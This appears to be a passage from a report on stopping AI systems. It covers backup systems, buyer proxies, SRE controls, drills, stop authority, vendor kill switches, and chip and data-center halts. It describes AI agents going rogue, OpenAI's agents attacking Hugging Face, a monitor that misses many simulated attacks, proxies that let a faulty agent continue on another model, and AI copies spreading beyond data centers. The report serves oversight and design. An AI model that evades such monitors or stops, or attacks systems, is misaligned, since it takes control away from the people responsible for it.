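The backup also has to be free of the fault that caused the stop. A second AI supplier could restore the bank's normal speed, but if both systems learned from the bank's past decisions, the second might reject the same applicants and continue the harm. The old scorecard might have the same flaw, so the bank should compare its results across districts before relying on it. The bank should also make sure the scorecard doesn't depend on the supplier or servers it has just shut off.

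A manual backup is impractical at high volumes. If the bank screened 4 million payments a day for fraud and 1% needed a three-minute review, the work would take 250 people. A simpler automatic rule, such as holding large payments to new recipients, would let most payments continue while a much smaller team checked the rest. Some fraud would get through, and some honest customers would have to wait, but the bank could switch the AI system off.

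### How buyers may respond to stop laws

Many buyers see a kill switch mainly as a threat to their services. After the June withdrawal cut off British users without warning, NEPIC, a British industry group, published a law firm's advice on kill switches as a growing business risk.

The US Defense Department objected to a supplier's control over its model in a different way. According to an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the government asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of Claude, including for mass domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human input. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the partnership and designated the company a supply-chain risk. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found the action was likely unlawful retaliation. The dispute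 was about permitted uses, so it is only indirect evidence about stops. But a customer that rejects a supplier's limits on use would probably also object to the supplier's power to withdraw the model, which could give developers a commercial reason to give up that power by contract.

Private companies can prepare for a withdrawal instead. In *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, the research firm Gartner advises them to adopt a "don't-trust-the-vendor" architecture. They would send their agents' requests through a proxy, like the gateways described earlier, and could switch to another developer's model or to an open-source model on their own servers. Gartner sells this kind of advice, and its note gives no figures on how many companies follow it, so the note is evidence only of how buyers may respond.

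If many buyers follow this advice, governments and developers will find it easier to stop a faulty model, because fewer services will fail with it. But if the fault is in the buyer's agent, such as a wrong instruction about whom to refund, the proxy will let the agent continue with another model. A developer's kill switch also can't stop an open-source model running on the buyer's own servers. Laws that require only developers to stop faulty systems could therefore encourage buyers to choose systems that those laws can't stop.

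Gartner also expects clients and insurers to ask companies whether they could stop an AI provider's model that "goes rogue". To answer yes, a company would need a proxy that can block every model as well as switch between them.

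## Making a stop cheaper and faster

A law can require companies to be able to stop an AI system, but engineers have to build the controls. Reliability engineers already have many of the necessary controls, which they use to end outages. This is the strongest argument against the claim that pursuing uptime makes AI systems harder to stop.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers facing a major outage to limit the damage before looking for the cause. They might send traffic away from broken servers or turn off part of the system. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond repair, freezing the whole system can be better than letting it run. Knight Capital's engineers instead searched for the fault while the system kept trading.

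*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), an article written in a collaboration with Google, recommends preparing a few actions that engineers can use to reduce the harm from many kinds of fault without fully understanding the problem. The retailer's engineer, for example, can withdraw the refund permission without knowing whether the model, its instructions or the courier's data caused the problem. Mace wants "panic buttons" that any on-call engineer would press "at the slightest suspicion they might help".

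Google's reliability engineers have also built such a button for their own AI agents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in Google's services. The agents can't change those services directly, so they send each proposed change to a separate system, which checks it and may require a person's approval. Because every change passes through that system, engineers can use its "Red Button" to pause all the agents' actions in progress, block new ones or make the agents ask for approval again. The paper describes what the button does but not how quickly it works.

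These examples show that a company devoted to uptime can also be good at stopping things. But a quick stop during an outage helps restore the service, while stopping the refund agent takes away a service that appears to work. An engineer who readily stops things during an outage may therefore still hesitate to stop the agent.

### From one permission to a whole model

The available controls range from very narrow to very broad:

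| Action | What it stops | Typical speed | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one agent's permission | One kind of action, such as refunds | At the next request, if the payment system checks each one | The agent's other work, and refunds already sent |
| Turn off a feature flag | One ability in every copy of the product | Seconds to about two minutes | Other features that could produce the same result |
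| Roll back a release | The newest version of the software | Minutes to tens of minutes | The previous version |
| Drain traffic | New requests to one location | Minutes to an hour | The same software elsewhere, and background jobs |
| Block all agents at a gateway | Every model call that passes through it | At the next call, if the gateway checks each one | Agents that use another route |
| Withdraw a model | All use of that model on cooperating services | Under five hours in June 2026 | Other models, and any published copies |

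A *feature flag* is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without installing new software. Servers that check for changes only once a minute cause much of the delay described earlier. tianpan.co estimates that a central system can instead push a change to them within a few seconds.

A *rollback* returns a service to an earlier version. Google Cloud calls it a reliability engineer's "fire extinguisher". Google's *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that made servers crash around the world. The engineer who made the change rolled it back within five minutes, after seeing colleagues complain that they had lost access to internal systems. The engineer did not yet know about the wider outage. Some services took up to an hour to recover. Google attributes part of the speed of the rollback to luck, because the engineer happened to be reading the messages.

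Rollbacks may become riskier as AI writes more code. If ten other changes followed the faulty one, a rollback removes those too, including any security fixes. With four times as many changes, which Google's engineers are preparing for, it would remove forty. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on feature flags, which can turn off only the faulty part.

A *staged release* limits the harm done before anyone decides to stop. If new instructions cause an agent service to issue 50 wrong refunds a second, the service issues 180,000 in an hour. If the company first gives the instructions to 1% of the agents, those agents issue 1,800 in an hour. This works only if someone checks the refunds before expanding the release.

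Engineers also need to know when to try a broader control. tianpan.co suggests writing each control's expected time beside it in the emergency instructions. If a flag normally takes 45 seconds and the agent is still active after 60, the engineer should use the next control.

### When a backup helps

A backup that can do the useful work without the AI system makes a stop cheaper. In the earlier example, a stop cost $200,000 and was worthwhile if the alarm had at least a 2% chance of being real. If call-center staff and a page of standard answers can prevent three quarters of that cost, it falls to $50,000 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. If nobody has tested the backup and it works only half the time, the average cost is $125,000 and the threshold is 1.25%.

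A Google accident shows how much spare capacity can help. During a routine test, engineers twice told an automated system to shut down the same small server site. A bug in how the system handled the second request queued the machines at all such sites worldwide for disk wiping. On-call engineers disabled all of their team's automation and moved traffic to larger sites, which Google had designed to handle the full load. Within an hour, users' requests were succeeding again, though perhaps more slowly. Restoring most of the lost capacity took three days, and the engineers could leave the automation off during that time because the larger sites were serving users.

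Redundancy has the opposite effect when the backup repeats the unwanted activity. Draining traffic from one group of servers helps if those servers are faulty, but if the refund agent's instructions are wrong, the other servers will issue the same wrong refunds. In a similar example from Mace, engineers move traffic away from a bad release and see the same errors half an hour later, when the release reaches the next servers.

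The retailer should therefore check whether the backup shares the agent's model, instructions, data or permission to pay. An employee with a phone and a list of orders shares few of these, but a second copy of the agent shares them all, so a stop order has to reach it as well.

### Targets and drills

A company can set a target for its time to stop, much as it does for uptime. Suppose it will accept $10,000 of harm after the decision to stop. A service that issues 50 wrong $40 refunds a second causes $2,000 of harm a second, so it must stop within five seconds. If the retailer's agent issues 25 wrong $40 refunds an hour, it causes $1,000 of harm an hour and can take ten hours to stop, so the retailer may not need an elaborate switch.

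One person should be responsible for the total time. Otherwise each team can add a small delay without anyone noticing the total. tianpan.co recommends giving this responsibility to the team that owns the AI feature and timing a real shutdown every quarter.

Drills matter because a switch can break without anyone noticing. If a switch breaks at random once a year on average, and engineers repair it whenever a drill reveals the fault, it will be broken about 37% of the time with yearly drills, 12% with quarterly drills and 4% with monthly drills. A two-minute monthly drill that takes the whole assistant offline would use less than 5% of the error budget for a 99.9% uptime target. A drill on refunds alone would use much less.

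In one exercise, Google engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers ended the exercise immediately, but their rollback failed because they had never tested it. They restored access within an hour by another method, which they had tested. Google now requires engineers to test rollbacks thoroughly before such large exercises.

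Few studies have measured how much time better tools save in an emergency. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving on-call engineers an AI-generated guess at the cause reduced the average time to limit the damage by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a reduction of about 44% in that time from dashboards that automatically gather evidence about an incident.

Both tools mainly speed up diagnosis. If engineers always acted first and diagnosed later, such tools would do little to help them limit the damage sooner. The results therefore suggest that, even at Google, engineers often need to know something about the cause before they can choose an action. The results come from ordinary outages, so stopping a harmful AI agent may take a different amount of time.

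### Who may stop the system

Toyota's car factories give assembly workers the authority to stop production. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord or presses a button beside the line to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station, then stops if the leader hasn't resolved the problem. The worker doesn't have to prove the problem is serious, and the leader's quick check keeps many false alarms from stopping production.

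The retailer could give its finance department a similar control. Staff there were the first to notice the wrong refunds, but they had to phone an engineer. A button that holds new refunds for half an hour would let them act at once and give the engineer time to investigate. If nobody had cleared the alarm by then, the hold would continue.

OpenAI adopted a comparable rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, teams stop the activity when they are unsure, whereas Anthropic kept Fable 5 running in June while it argued with officials about the danger.

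The rule is still slow for a fast agent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern, so a pause could come an hour after that. An agent service performing 50 actions a second could perform 180,000 in that hour. The rule also applies to OpenAI's own training and testing, where a pause doesn't interrupt paying customers. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

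OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, after setting stricter safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company accepted a substantial delay, but again no customer lost a service.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. This would remove the wait for staff, but the shutdown would depend on a monitor detecting the problem. Anthropic tested one of its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 every time and caught eight every time, so a single run would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the rate for ordinary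 misbehavior could be quite different.

Engineers with the authority to stop a system also need protection from blame. Many precautionary stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and an engineer who expects blame for each one will wait for stronger evidence. Google tells its engineers to write *blameless postmortems*, reports that look for faults in systems and procedures instead of blaming individuals. A company could review needless stops the same way and not count them against the error budget.

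### When the switch causes the harm

Making a system easier to stop also makes it easier to stop by mistake. Google's disk-wiping accident was partly an accidental shutdown. The automation queried a database for the machines at a site and got an empty result, which the database treated as every machine at every such site. A simple check limiting each shutdown command to one site would have contained the error.

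An attacker could also use a kill switch to take a service offline. Requiring two people to approve every stop would make this harder, but it would slow down legitimate stops too. The retailer can reduce this conflict by requiring two approvals only for the more expensive stops. Stopping only refunds is cheap, so one person could reasonably do it alone. Stopping the whole assistant costs about fifty times as much in the earlier example, so a second approval may be worth a short delay.

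A stop can also make an emergency worse. In 2016, engineers tried to end a YouTube outage by dropping some of its traffic, but this risky process caused further failures. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude that engineers should accept riskier remedies only for more severe outages, and should practice them beforehand. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage shows that even a familiar switch can fail when engineers use it on something new.

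Mace recommends having a few good controls rather than many because all of these controls need maintenance. A small company may do better with two tested switches, one for refunds and one for the whole assistant, than with a dozen that nobody has used.

### What AI vendors offer

Most large AI providers have some way to cut off a customer or a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to govern AI models in use and rates fifteen as "currently deployable", including an off-switch. As evidence for the off-switch, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, all of which it describes as offering one partially.

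The rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but it doesn't show that a stop would be fast or complete. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows the company to slow, suspend or end a customer's access. For OpenAI, Ansari cites a page that gives customers notice before OpenAI retires a model, which is nearly the opposite of an emergency stop. He also rates the off-switch inadequate against a highly skilled person who retrains a model to evade controls, although controls outside the model may still work.

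Users may have less control than providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that people using Perplexity's Comet or the Browser Use agent could not easily intervene once they had given it a task. The survey covers products as of the end of 2025, and both agents may have changed since.

Some companies now sell kill switches for agents. MuleSoft's can stop a request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. MuleSoft claims that on most platforms the only other way to stop an agent is to shut down the software that runs it, which also stops every healthy agent running there. MuleSoft has an interest in making the alternatives look bad, but the survey found a similar limitation on some business platforms.

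According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the product works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and customers have to add it to each connection they want to protect. An agent that reaches a model through a connection they forgot would presumably keep working.

Okta, which manages logins and permissions, sells a kill switch that never activates automatically. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorizes it. These steps prevent the agent from obtaining new access tokens, but if it already holds one that remains valid for an hour, it might be able to keep acting for that long. The retailer should test this before relying on the switch.

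### Stops beyond one company

Stopping AI systems across many companies or countries requires control over the computers they run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, examines what governments would need. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centers or restricting computing there. They rate chips that enforce limits themselves and controls on personal computers as much less ready. These are preliminary estimates of technical readiness, and governments would still have to agree to act.

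The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed one kind of chip control in 2024. As Axios describes it, an AI chip would run only with a valid license, so withholding the license would eventually stop whatever was running on it. This resembles the expiring permission that the retailer could give its refund agent. The risk is similar but on a much larger scale, because a failure in the licensing system could shut down AI services at hospitals and banks at the same time.

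In an emergency, the location of the AI system matters most. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to known data centers. If it has spread to many personal computers, finding every copy may be impossible. They suggest research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would also cut power to people who have nothing to do with the system.
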